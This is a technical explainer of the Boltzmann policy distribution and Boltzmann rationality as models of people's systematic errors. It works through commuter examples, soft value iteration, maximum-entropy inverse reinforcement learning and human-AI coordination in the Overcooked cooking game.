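# Modelling people's systematic errors with the Boltzmann policy distribution

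## What are systematic errors, and why does an AI partner need to predict them?

The Boltzmann policy distribution is a mathematical model of how people behave when they pursue a goal imperfectly. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* for AI systems that have to predict what people will do or work alongside them. The usual model treats a person's mistakes as noise, each independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan start from the fact that people repeat their behaviour, including their mistakes, so watching someone for a few minutes should improve predictions of what that person does next.

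In their example, a commuter walks to the office by one of three routes, A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, and the observer knows that he wants to get to work quickly. He takes A four days in a row. Most people would then predict A for day five. Boltzmann rationality, the usual model, still puts most of its probability on B, because it treats each detour as an independent mistake.

That would be correct for a different commuter. Another man might also want the quickest way but be absent-minded, so that each morning he has about a one in four chance of drifting onto A, regardless of what he did the day before.

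*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* found that a significant fraction of travellers on the London Underground did not take their best route. A strike forced many of them to try something else, and the change in behaviour lasted, which suggests that they had been repeating a mistake. A longer route is not always a mistake, though. *Do People Use the Shortest Path?* analysed recorded trips and found that about 70% of commutes took less than 20% longer than the fastest route, and the rest took longer still. Some of those drivers may have been dropping off a child, or may have liked the other road better. A detour is an error only relative to an assumed goal, so an observer who assumes the wrong goal will mistake sensible behaviour for a bad habit.

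### States, policies and predictions

Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, and the definitions here follow the textbook treatment by Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*. A *state* is the situation a person is in: the commuter at his front door in the morning. An *action* is what he does there, such as setting off along A. The next state depends only on the present state and action, perhaps with some chance involved. A *reward* is a number that scores an action in a state. Suppose it is minus the minutes walked: −20 for B, −25 for A and −35 for C. The *return* is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

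r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, five mornings on B have a return of about −82, and five mornings on A about −102.

A *trajectory* is one sequence of states and actions, such as the commuter's actual week. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation. For example, at the front door the commuter chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The policy still applies next Monday, after the week's trajectory has ended on Friday.

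An observer who does not know the commuter's policy can spread probability over several candidates. This distribution is called the *prior* before any observation and the *posterior* after it has been updated on the observed actions with Bayes' rule. Ignoring route C, suppose that one commuter in five is an A-walker, who takes A with probability 0.9, and the others are B-walkers, who take A with probability 0.1. The forecast for A on the first morning is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the commuter takes A, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior of each candidate by the probability of A under that candidate, which gives 0.18 for the A-walker and 0.08 for the B-walker, and then rescales the two numbers to add up to one. The probability that he is an A-walker rises from 0.20 to 0.69, and the forecast for A on the second morning rises to 0.65. After four mornings on A, the forecast is just under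 0.90.

If the absent-minded commuter has a 0.26 probability of taking A every day, the forecast for the first morning is the same for him as for a stranger from the mixed population. After four detours, the forecast is 0.90 for the stranger but still 0.26 for the absent-minded commuter.

This is the difference that *systematic suboptimality* names: departures from the best behaviour that are consistent over time, so that past errors predict future ones. The test is to hold the current state fixed and ask whether earlier actions still change the forecast of the next one. In symbols, with s for states and a for actions,

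P(aₜ | sₜ, earlier states and actions) ≠ P(aₜ | sₜ).

Laidlaw and Dragan measure the dependence as the mutual information between the actions at two times, given the states at those times. It is zero when one action carries no information about the other.

The condition "given the state" matters because the present state already reflects some past actions. Even a model with no memory can predict that a cook who has just picked up an onion will probably walk to the pot, because the onion in his hand is part of the present state. Given the state, past actions still help with prediction because the observer does not know which policy the person has and can infer it from what he did. This is true even if the person himself remembers none of it. An observer who already knew the A-walker's policy would learn nothing from one more walk along A.

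Errors can also carry over between different states. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people usually respond the same way when a situation recurs, and respond similarly in similar situations. They suggest consistent biases, muscle memory and limited mental computing power as reasons. Dragan's lecture slides, *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, give a longer list of reasons why people depart from the best action: they misjudge how the world responds to them, they cannot plan far enough ahead, they are averse to risk or too optimistic, or they are still learning. Most of these causes would persist from one minute to the next. But a person who is learning will at some point stop making the mistake, and a model that relies on the person's past errors will keep predicting it for some time afterwards.

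Researchers can compare models of people by scoring their forecasts with *cross-entropy*, the average negative log-probability a model gave to the actions people took. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model scores 0 for an action it gave a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. Suppose the commuter takes A five mornings in a row. A model that gives A a probability of 0.26 every morning averages 1.35. The observer who updates also scores 1.35 on the first morning, but then scores 0.42, 0.15, and about 0.11 on each of the last two, for an average of 0.43.

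### The Overcooked kitchen

Most of the evidence about the Boltzmann policy distribution comes from a two-player cooking game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues adapted it from the commercial video game Overcooked to study cooperation between people and AI in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, and they aim to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At every timestep, each player chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. A model that gives all six actions equal probability therefore has a cross-entropy of about 1.79, whatever the person does.

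The rules are simple, and the difficulty comes from the floor plans. In Cramped Room, the players bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for a different job. Coordination Ring has a loop that two players can walk around only if they agree on a direction. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter is more efficient than carrying them around it. Forced Coordination separates the players so that neither can serve a dish alone.

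Laidlaw and Dragan use three of the five kitchens: Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Four hundred timesteps correspond to about a minute of play, and the recorded games between people run to about 1,200, or three minutes. A model that is to learn a player's habits within one game has that long to do it. (The rules had changed slightly after the recordings. Players now have to "interact" to start the soup cooking, where it used to start by itself, and Laidlaw and Dragan inserted the missing actions into the old games.)

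### Imperfect opponents and imperfect partners

AI systems became very strong at chess, Go and poker without any model of human error. When two people play them, these games are *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Every finite game of this kind has an optimal strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees a player a certain value no matter what the opponent does. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives this result, the minimax theorem, as a reason why such games are easier to analyse than most situations in life. Programs can find such strategies through *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a balanced game the resulting player does not lose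 on average against any opponent, and the opponent's blunders work in its favour.

Mistakes that would help an AI against a human opponent can hurt it when the two share a score. Carroll and colleagues show this with two small games in which the AI moves first and the human second. In the competitive game, the AI goes right, where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI goes left because the best joint outcome, worth 8, is there. The human again makes a mistake, and both receive 1, the lowest payoff available. Planning for a perfect opponent assumes the worst reply, so a mistake can't lower the AI's score, while planning for a perfect partner assumes the best reply, so a mistake can't raise it.

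A cooperative agent can also play safe, but the minimum this guarantees is often worthless. In Forced Coordination, a player whose partner does nothing will never serve a soup, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

Even a person who made no errors could be hard for an AI to work with. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that in complex cooperative games there may be arbitrarily many conventions for working together, and people use only a few of them. Their clearest example is language, since an agent that learned to communicate entirely through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even with more computing power. An AI partner can therefore fail because the person makes errors, or because the person plays well but follows a different convention from the AI's. In both cases, the AI needs to know what that person is likely to do.

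Carroll and colleagues describe a person and an AI failing to coordinate in a kitchen. A soup is ready, and the person stands near it and near the dishes. The AI faces a second pot, which still needs an onion. Given the layout, the person should turn round and fetch the onion while the AI serves the soup, but he seems about to pick up a dish instead. An AI that assumes he will make the right choice keeps heading for its own dish dispenser, so both get dishes for the same soup and nobody fills the second pot.

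If he did this only occasionally and at random, the agent could do little except hedge, but if he does it with every soup, the agent can leave the dishes to him and fetch the onions. That is then the *best response* to him, meaning the policy that earns the most reward with a given partner or distribution of partners, although it would be the wrong policy with a perfect cook. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports this kind of adjustment in games with real people, where the agent prepares onions for the next pot when it predicts that the human will deliver the soup.

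### How to prepare for people

One way to learn what people do is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network on recorded human play to output the action a person took in each situation, usually by minimising cross-entropy. An AI partner can then practise against the clone and learn a best response to it. But someone first has to collect and clean recordings from the same task. Carroll and colleagues gathered about 16 games between people for each kitchen, some 18,000 timesteps. Because that is little data for a neural network, they also designed its input features by hand. They trained one clone on half of the games for the AI to practise with, and another on the other half as a *human proxy*, a stand-in for a real person when they tested the AI. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) still tests its agents with such proxies in the same five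 kitchens. A clone may not transfer to a new environment, and then someone has to collect new recordings there.

Another approach trains the AI with many artificial partners instead of people. Plain self-play has only one partner, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, note that it produces agents that overfit to that partner. Training with a varied population is meant to prevent this, but it requires a simulator of the task, a reward to train on and a good deal of computing power. The right amount of variety is harder to get, because real people fall outside a population that varies too little, while too much variety leaves the agent unable to rely on anything about its partner. In a variant described by Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, language models write a cooperative policy as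 a program and revise it after self-play games, having been told that it must work with independently made partners. Agents produced by any of these methods may cooperate well, but the training does not supply an explicit model of the human that could be used to predict what a person will do next or infer what that person wants.

The remaining approach derives behaviour from a goal. Dragan contrasts cloning, which treats people as black boxes, with this approach, which treats them as agents with intent. A *reward-based human model* uses a reward function and a model of the environment to predict which behaviour would serve the goal and how likely people are to fall short of it. It needs no recordings from the task. In Overcooked the reward is clear from the rules; elsewhere it may have to be inferred from a modest amount of behaviour observed in other environments. Boltzmann rationality and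 the Boltzmann policy distribution are both models of this type. Both also need people to be reasonably good at the task, and Laidlaw and Dragan accept that neither may predict well when a person is very far from optimal.

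## Why can Boltzmann rationality not learn from a person's past mistakes?

Boltzmann rationality is the model in which a person follows a trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × return of the trajectory)

The sign ∝ means that one still has to divide the values on the right by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly higher return raises probability. Its inverse is the *temperature*, a name that comes from physics, where the same formula describes how the particles of a gas spread over energy levels. For the commuter with routes of 20, 25 and 35 minutes, the forecasts for a single morning are:

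| β | B (20 min) | A (25 min) | C (35 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards.

### Where the formula comes from

The Boltzmann model comes partly from psychology. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on how robots should predict people, starts from R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which holds that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If the council closes route C, the odds of someone choosing route B over route A don't change. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. The axiom does not specify the weights, so the Boltzmann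 model adds the assumption that each weight is the exponential of the option's reward.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the formula differently. They wanted to infer what drivers care about from the routes they take. Many distributions over routes fit the same averages, such as motorway miles or left turns per trip. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, because it is "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires". When each action has a single possible outcome, that distribution is given by the Boltzmann formula.

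This way of choosing assumes that people's mistakes are independent of one another, without requiring any evidence that they are. Two towns could have the same average, with people taking route A on 26% of mornings. In the first town, everyone is absent-minded. In the second, one person in five is an A-walker and the others are B-walkers, as in the earlier example. The maximum-entropy principle selects the first town because independent mornings are more uncertain than correlated ones.

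Boltzmann rationality does have strong advantages. It has one parameter when the reward is known, and may need only a few more when the reward is unknown. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and represented the city's road network with more than 300,000 segments. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, describing roads by 22 features such as speed and type of turn, and used the same reward weights for every destination. On 7,403 other trips, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that assumed the fastest route. The gain was modest, but the weights can be applied to destinations that no driver in the records visited. Laidlaw and Dragan also point to robots that help a person reach an unknown goal using only what the robots observe during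 the task.

### Why the past drops out

Suppose the observer knows the commuter's goal and knows that β is 0.2. Leaving discounting aside, the return of a week is the sum of five rewards, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(β(r₁ + … + r₅)) = exp(βr₁) × … × exp(βr₅)

The probability of a whole week is therefore the product of five probabilities, one per morning. The forecast for Friday after four detours is the probability of five As divided by the probability of four, which is 0.26⁵ / 0.26⁴ = 0.26, the same as the forecast on Monday.

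The commuter is an easy case, because he starts from the same front door whatever he did the day before. In a kitchen, each action changes what the cook can do next. The result still holds, thanks to a cancellation. Split the return of a trajectory at the present state into the reward the person has already collected and the reward still to come. The weight of the trajectory is then

exp(β × past return) × exp(β × future return).

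All the continuations open to the person share the same past, so the first factor cancels when one rescales the probabilities. What remains is

P(aₜ | everything so far) = W(sₜ, aₜ) / W(sₜ),

where W(sₜ, aₜ) is the sum of exp(β × future return) over all continuations that begin with action aₜ, and W(sₜ) is the same sum over all continuations from sₜ. How the person got to sₜ appears nowhere. The right-hand side gives a probability for each action in each situation, which makes it a policy.

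Adding up the continuations one by one would take far too long, since their number grows exponentially with the length of the task. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual shortcut, *soft value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the task. With β written in, it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V over the possible next states)

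V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

Q is the value of an action in a state, and V is the value of the state. An ordinary planner would set V to the largest Q. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a softened maximum, which is also higher when there are several good alternatives. The resulting π is the *maximum-entropy policy*, which a computer can calculate before anyone has observed the person.

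Laidlaw and Dragan state the consequence in one line:

P(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ) = π(aₜ | sₜ)

So the mutual information between actions at different times, given the states, is zero. The model allows for mistakes, but past mistakes don't change its predictions. At β = 0.2, it gives the commuter about a 30% chance of a mistake every morning, no matter how many he has already made.

The result depends on scoring behaviour one step at a time. If the reward included a bonus for repeating yesterday's route, the model would predict repetition. But then yesterday's route would have to be part of the state, and the modeller would have to know about the habit beforehand and enter it as something the commuter likes.

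With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the trajectory formula taken literally shrinks Friday's differences in reward and raises Friday's forecast for A to 0.31, while soft value iteration gives 0.26 every day. Gleave and Toyer can make the two agree only by raising the probabilities of later actions to fractional powers, but then the trajectory probabilities no longer add up to one. In both versions, Friday's forecast doesn't depend on what happened from Monday to Thursday.

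### Environments with chance in them

Even without discounting, the trajectory formula and the maximum-entropy policy match exactly only when the environment is *deterministic*, meaning that each action has one possible outcome. For other environments, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used an approximation that multiplies the weight of each trajectory by the probability of the chance events in it. The approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

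Gleave and Toyer use the example of a risky shortcut to show how this can go wrong. For the commuter, suppose walking always takes 20 minutes, while the bus takes 10 minutes half the time and 40 minutes otherwise. The bus averages 25 minutes, so it is the worse choice. At β = 0.2, the approximation still gives the bus a probability of 0.79, because it gives the 10-minute ride far more weight than the 40-minute one, as if the commuter could choose which ride he gets.

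*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this by using *causal entropy*, which measures the uncertainty of each action given only what the person could know when taking it, so that later events cannot influence earlier choices. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the correction as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment's randomness. In soft value iteration, the average over next states is outside the exponential, so the bus is worth −25 and its probability falls to 0.27. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses the causal version, applying it to models of very large populations.

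Laidlaw and Dragan equate the trajectory formula with the maximum-entropy policy, which is imprecise for a task with any randomness. Overcooked is such a task, because each cook is a source of randomness to the other. The criticism of Boltzmann rationality still holds, though, because the causal version also produces a single policy π(a | s), whose probabilities are different but still don't depend on the past.

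Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that, among all predictors consistent with the observed averages, theirs has the smallest worst-case log-loss (cross-entropy). The worst case is somebody like the absent-minded commuter, whose next move is as hard to guess as the averages allow. A man with a habit is easier to predict, but a fixed policy cannot use the habit to improve its predictions.

### What past actions can still reveal

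The derivation assumed that the observer knows both the goal and β, and Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter example also assumes that the goal is known. An observer who is unsure of either can assign probabilities to several versions of the model and update them as the person acts. Past actions then improve the forecast, but only by providing information about the goal or the overall level of noise.

Treating the commuter's choices as noisy helps the observer predict them only a little. After four mornings on A, he seems more careless than β = 0.2 implies, so the observer lowers its estimate of β. But no value of β gives A a probability above 0.35. The best fit to the four mornings is close to β = 0.05, where B is still the most likely route and C, which he has never taken, has a probability of about one in five. For any positive β, a worse route is never more likely than a better one.

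Uncertainty about the goal has a larger effect on the forecast. Suppose the observer allows a 10% chance that the commuter enjoys route A so much that it is worth ten minutes to him. After four mornings on A, that chance rises to 87%, and the predicted probability that he takes A rises to 0.66. The forecast is much better, but if the commuter is mistaken about the distance, the observer has learned something false about him. An assistant that acted on this belief would send him along the slow road because it believed he enjoyed it.

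Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, notes that for any distribution over trajectories, some cost function will reproduce it, so a sufficiently flexible reward could account for every habit a person has. Laidlaw and Dragan accept this, but point out that learning such a reward amounts to imitation learning and loses the advantages of the simple model. In Overcooked, a flexible reward can hardly explain the players' habits, since they know what earns points.

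### Repairs that keep the formula

The least drastic fix is to measure β, which researchers often leave at 1 or set by rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) give a person a known goal, collect some feedback and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. They then use that β to infer unknown goals. The feedback may be a demonstration, a comparison between two trajectories or a decision to stop the robot, since the Boltzmann formula can describe all three as choices.

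In simulated grid worlds, a fitted β led to much better inferences than β = 1 when the simulated people were very noisy, and did about as well as knowing the true value. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. If the commuter wants to be quick, the probability that he takes A on a given morning is at most exp(−5β), which is 0.37 at β = 0.2 but 0.007 at β = 1, so an observer who assumes β = 1 will almost rule out the true goal after one detour. Underestimating β did less harm because the choices of someone who makes no mistakes fit the true goal whatever β the observer assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when inferring goals. If the goal is known and the task is to forecast actions, a β that is too low also makes the forecasts worse. For a commuter who always takes B, the cross-entropy is 0.35 at β = 0.2 and below 0.01 at β = 1.

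They also simulated people with consistent biases. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who attend mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, though it often did much worse than a model that included the bias. It did not help with people who overrate the chance of good outcomes. The fitted β also did better in a study with seven real users, who had to give demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls. So a single noise level can account for enough of some biases to make it easier to work out what a person wants, but it cannot represent a repeated, specific mistake, for the same reason that A stayed below 0.35.

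A finer-grained version lets β differ from one judgement to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a language model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The standard assumption is

P(person prefers answer 1) = logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)),

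where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the answers. Horter and colleagues have a second language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias lies behind the person's choice. They then set β = logistic(k(θ − D)), with k and θ tuned on validation data, so that β falls towards 0 as the suspicion of bias grows.

In the training data, the biased answer won three times out of four. With a fixed β, the trained model gave the correct answer in under 2% of cases on the larger of two test sets. With the adjusted β, it did so in 67.6% of cases, compared with 42.4% before any training. All the fixed values failed similarly, as expected, because a single β for all comparisons only rescales the rewards. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types that the judge recognised with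 more than 85% accuracy, but hardly rose on the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%. The biased preferences were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles real annotators' errors.

Boltzmann rationality models people only through a fitted β. Psychologists demonstrate the conjunction fallacy with a description of a politically active woman called Linda. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. When the judge detects this error, β drops towards 0 and the model treats the preference as a coin toss, which stops the error from corrupting the reward. But the next person will probably make the same error, and a model that treats the preference as a coin toss gives this only a 50% chance.

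*LESS is More* repairs a different fault, which comes from Luce's axiom. Suppose a map lists route B twice, once for each pavement. The Boltzmann model counts two trajectories, and at β = 0.2 the probability of A falls from 0.26 to 0.15, although nothing has changed for the commuter. The LESS model divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how many similar ones there are, so that near-duplicates share their probability. In a user study, LESS explained people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann model did. Applied to each morning's choice, however, LESS gives the same forecast on Friday as on Monday, whatever the commuter has done in between. (Applied to whole weeks, the similarity measure could link one day to another, but the link would reflect how crowded the options are, and nothing about this commuter.)

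Lerner's proposal comes closest to representing a particular habit. It replaces the constant β with a function β(s), which multiplies the reward in each state, so that a person can be expert in one part of a task and clumsy in another. If β is 0.2 everywhere except along route A, where it is 0.1, the forecast for A rises to 0.81. The forecast rises because halving β along A makes the minutes spent there count for half as much, which in effect changes the reward. Lerner concedes that one person's data cannot distinguish a change in β from a change in the reward, so the method needs recordings of several people who share a goal. Once β(s) is fixed, the independence result applies again, and further mistakes change the forecast only if the observer keeps updating β(s).

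There is little evidence for Lerner's model. He generated behaviour from it in a small grid world and recovered the parameters in an example, but did not compile systematic results. He planned to fit the model to Overcooked recordings from 88 people and compare its forecasts with those of the Boltzmann policy distribution, but did not run those experiments.

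## What is the Boltzmann policy distribution?

Boltzmann rationality assigns the commuter a single policy, so its forecast is the same every morning. The *Boltzmann policy distribution* (BPD) instead spreads probability over all the policies he might have. Laidlaw and Dragan define it by applying the exponential to policies where the older model applies it to trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected return, the average return over any randomness in the environment and the policy.

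Under the BPD, a person draws a policy once, at the start, and then follows it, whereas under Boltzmann rationality he makes a fresh draw at every step. Good policies are more likely to be drawn than bad ones. The earlier example with A-walkers and B-walkers worked like the BPD, but it had only two policies, and the share of each was a guess. The BPD covers every policy, and the reward largely determines the shares.

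### The base distribution

The exponential does not define a distribution by itself. The commuter's chance of taking A can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many policies, and one has to decide how to weight them before considering the reward. This weighting is the *base distribution*. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of putting probability on sets of numbers that add up to one, separately for each situation:

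base(π) ∝ product of π(a | s)^(α − 1) over all situations s and actions a

The full density of a policy is base(π) × exp(βJ(π)), rescaled to a total of one.

The *concentration* α sets how consistent people are. At α = 1, the exponent is zero, and all ways of dividing probability among the actions are equally likely. Below 1, the density is highest at the extremes, where one action has nearly all the probability. With two routes and α = 0.2, about two thirds of people in the base distribution choose the same route on at least 90% of mornings, compared with a fifth at α = 1. When α is well above 1, almost everybody mixes the routes about equally.

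The base distribution favours neither route. At α = 0.2, it contains as many people who consistently take the slow road as people who consistently take the fast one, and the factor exp(βJ) then makes the slow-road people rarer. The *rationality coefficient* β therefore sets how much reward people may lose through their errors. Boltzmann rationality has only this parameter, whereas the Boltzmann policy distribution also has α, which sets whether a person who makes errors makes the same one each time.

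For Cramped Room, one of the Overcooked kitchens, Laidlaw and Dragan plotted the distribution over policies in a single situation with six possible actions. At α = 0.2, nearly every policy commits to one of three actions. At α = 1, policies tend to randomise across all six. Boltzmann rationality is a single point in the plot. The mutual information between actions at different times was higher at α = 0.2 than at α = 1.

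They chose 0.2 for their main experiments, and it also predicted real players better than 1 did. They report only those two values, so 0.1 or 0.4 might have done better.

### From observed actions to a forecast

The observer updates the distribution with Bayes' rule, as in the example with two kinds of walker:

P(π | history) ∝ P(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)

The chance events in the environment drop out, because their probabilities are the same under every policy. To predict the next action, the observer averages the policies' own predictions, weighted by this posterior:

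P(aₜ | history) = ∫ π(aₜ | sₜ) P(π | history) dπ

Each policy looks only at the present state, but the average depends on the past through the weights.

It helps to see what would happen without any reward. The update would then reduce to counting. With K possible actions, if the person has been in a situation N times and has taken a particular action n of those times, the forecast for that action is

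(n + α) / (N + Kα).

In a kitchen with six possible actions, seeing a person take an action once raises the predicted probability of that action from 0.17 to 0.55 if α is 0.2, but only to 0.29 if α is 1. With a smaller α, the observer infers a habit from fewer observations.

Laidlaw and Dragan consider the objection that updating on a person's actions is just imitation learning. The counting rule shows that the objection is partly right. In a situation the person has faced many times, the observed actions dominate and the two approaches converge. They differ when he faces a new situation, because counting gives every action a one-in-six chance, while the BPD still uses the reward to predict what he will do.

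### Two routes, worked through

The following figures are a calculation from the formula, made for illustration, and describe no real commuters. Keep only routes A and B, which are five minutes apart, and let p be the commuter's chance of taking A, the slower one. A policy is then just the number p. Its expected return falls in proportion to p, so the density is

density of p ∝ p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(α − 1) × exp(−kp),

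where k is β times the return lost by always taking A. With β = 0.4 and one morning's delay of five minutes, k is 2. After n mornings on A, the observer multiplies the density by pⁿ, and the forecast for A is the average of p under the result.

| Model | First morning | After one A | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPD, α = 0.2, k = 2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
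| BPD, α = 1, k = 2 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| BPD, α = 0.2, k = 10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Boltzmann rationality, weight 2 per choice | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the top row, a single detour makes A the more likely route. Most commuters in this population nearly always stick to one route, so one who has taken A once probably takes it nearly every time. At α = 1 the same detour is weaker evidence, because many commuters in that population mix the routes.

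The first column shows that raising α also makes the modelled people less competent. The top two rows both have k = 2, but their forecasts for the first morning are 0.20 and 0.34. A larger α puts more of the base distribution on people who mix routes and less on people who consistently walk B, whose weight the reward increases. At α = 5 the forecast starts at 0.45 and reaches only 0.61 after four detours. To keep people equally competent, a modeller who raises α therefore has to raise β as well.

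At the other end, as α shrinks towards 0, the only policies left are always A, with weight exp(−2), and always B, with weight 1. The forecast probability of a detour on the first morning is then 0.12, the same as under Boltzmann rationality. After one detour it jumps to 1, while the Boltzmann rationality forecast stays at 0.12.

The BPD can also adapt its forecasts to someone who has no habit. If the commuter takes A one morning and B the next, the forecast for A at α = 0.2 is 0.36, because someone who nearly always takes the same route would be unlikely to switch. Over many mornings, the forecast converges to how often he actually takes A, whether that is 90% of the time or, as with the absent-minded commuter, 25%.

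### Beta depends on the horizon

The third row of the table uses the same β and daily delay but sums the delay over five mornings, so k is 10. The forecast for A starts at 0.02, because a man who always takes A now loses 25 minutes instead of five, and a policy that loses so much time is rare to begin with. After four detours, the forecast is still only 0.55.

Boltzmann rationality doesn't have this problem. Its daily forecast stays at 0.12 when rewards are summed over five mornings, because each morning's choice affects only that morning's reward. Under the BPD, the person chooses a whole way of behaving, and the reward he loses by it grows with the time he will follow it. Getting back to the first row with a five-morning horizon would require lowering β from 0.4 to 0.08. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the horizon, and the same β does not describe equally careless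 people in the two models.

In Laidlaw and Dragan's example, a commuter chooses among three routes, with rewards of 4 for A, 5 for B and 1 for C. After the commuter has taken A for four days, Boltzmann rationality predicts B with probability 72%, while the BPD predicts A with probability 73%. Both figures can be reproduced with β = 1 and α = 1 if a policy's return counts only one day. However, their general definition sums discounted rewards over an unlimited future. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they use in Overcooked, a loss that recurs at every timestep counts about 100 times as much as a single loss.

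In Overcooked, they set the temperature, 1/β, to 0.1 for both models, which they report was the highest value that did not lead to a return near zero. They therefore chose β to keep the simulated cooks delivering soup, rather than fitting it to real players' errors.

A short calculation suggests why a higher temperature fails. Suppose that a task pays only if the player picks the right one of six actions in each of 20 situations. Among policies that always take the same action in a given situation, only one in 6²⁰ succeeds. For the successful policies to hold as much total probability as all the others, β times the payoff has to reach 20 × log 6, or about 36. If a higher temperature lowers β so that the product falls below 36, the failing policies hold more of the total probability, and the distribution mostly describes people who never finish the task.

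### More than one situation

Most tasks involve many situations, and the return links them, because how much an error lowers the return depends on how often the person gets into a position to make it.

Suppose route A passes a fork where the commuter can take a wrong turn, and that if he always goes by A, always turning wrong there would lower β times his expected return by 2. In that case, the BPD with α = 0.2 gives the wrong turn a probability of 0.20 at the outset. If he goes by A only one morning in ten, always turning wrong lowers his expected return by a tenth as much, and the initial probability rises to 0.46. Boltzmann rationality gives 0.12 in both cases. The BPD thus allows for more mistakes in places people rarely visit, unless mistakes there reduce the return enough to compensate. That seems reasonable for someone who has had little reason to learn the way, though Laidlaw and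 Dragan do not test it separately.

The BPD links two situations only if the return does, because the base distribution treats each situation independently. If the commuter's morning route has no effect on his evening, the density splits into a morning factor and an evening factor, and an observer who watches him every morning for a year learns nothing about his way home. This is in tension with Laidlaw and Dragan's view that habits carry over between similar situations. The neural network that approximates the distribution may add some of the missing links, because it computes the probabilities for all situations from the same random numbers.

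The paper's small apple-picking example shows the separation. A person walks round an obstacle to a tree, picks an apple and walks back to a basket. In the distribution computed for this task, one random number ended up controlling the direction on the way out, and another ended up controlling the direction on the way back.

### The same formula in planning

The formula is older than its use for predicting people. Researchers in *planning as inference* use statistical methods to find good policies, treating the policy as an unknown quantity and giving higher probability to policies that earn more. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, describe the prevailing approach as multiplying a prior over the policy's parameters by the exponential of its expected reward. Apart from β, this is the same formula as the BPD. Laidlaw and Dragan's contribution was to treat the distribution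 as a population of people and update it on one person's actions, whereas in planning there is no person to observe.

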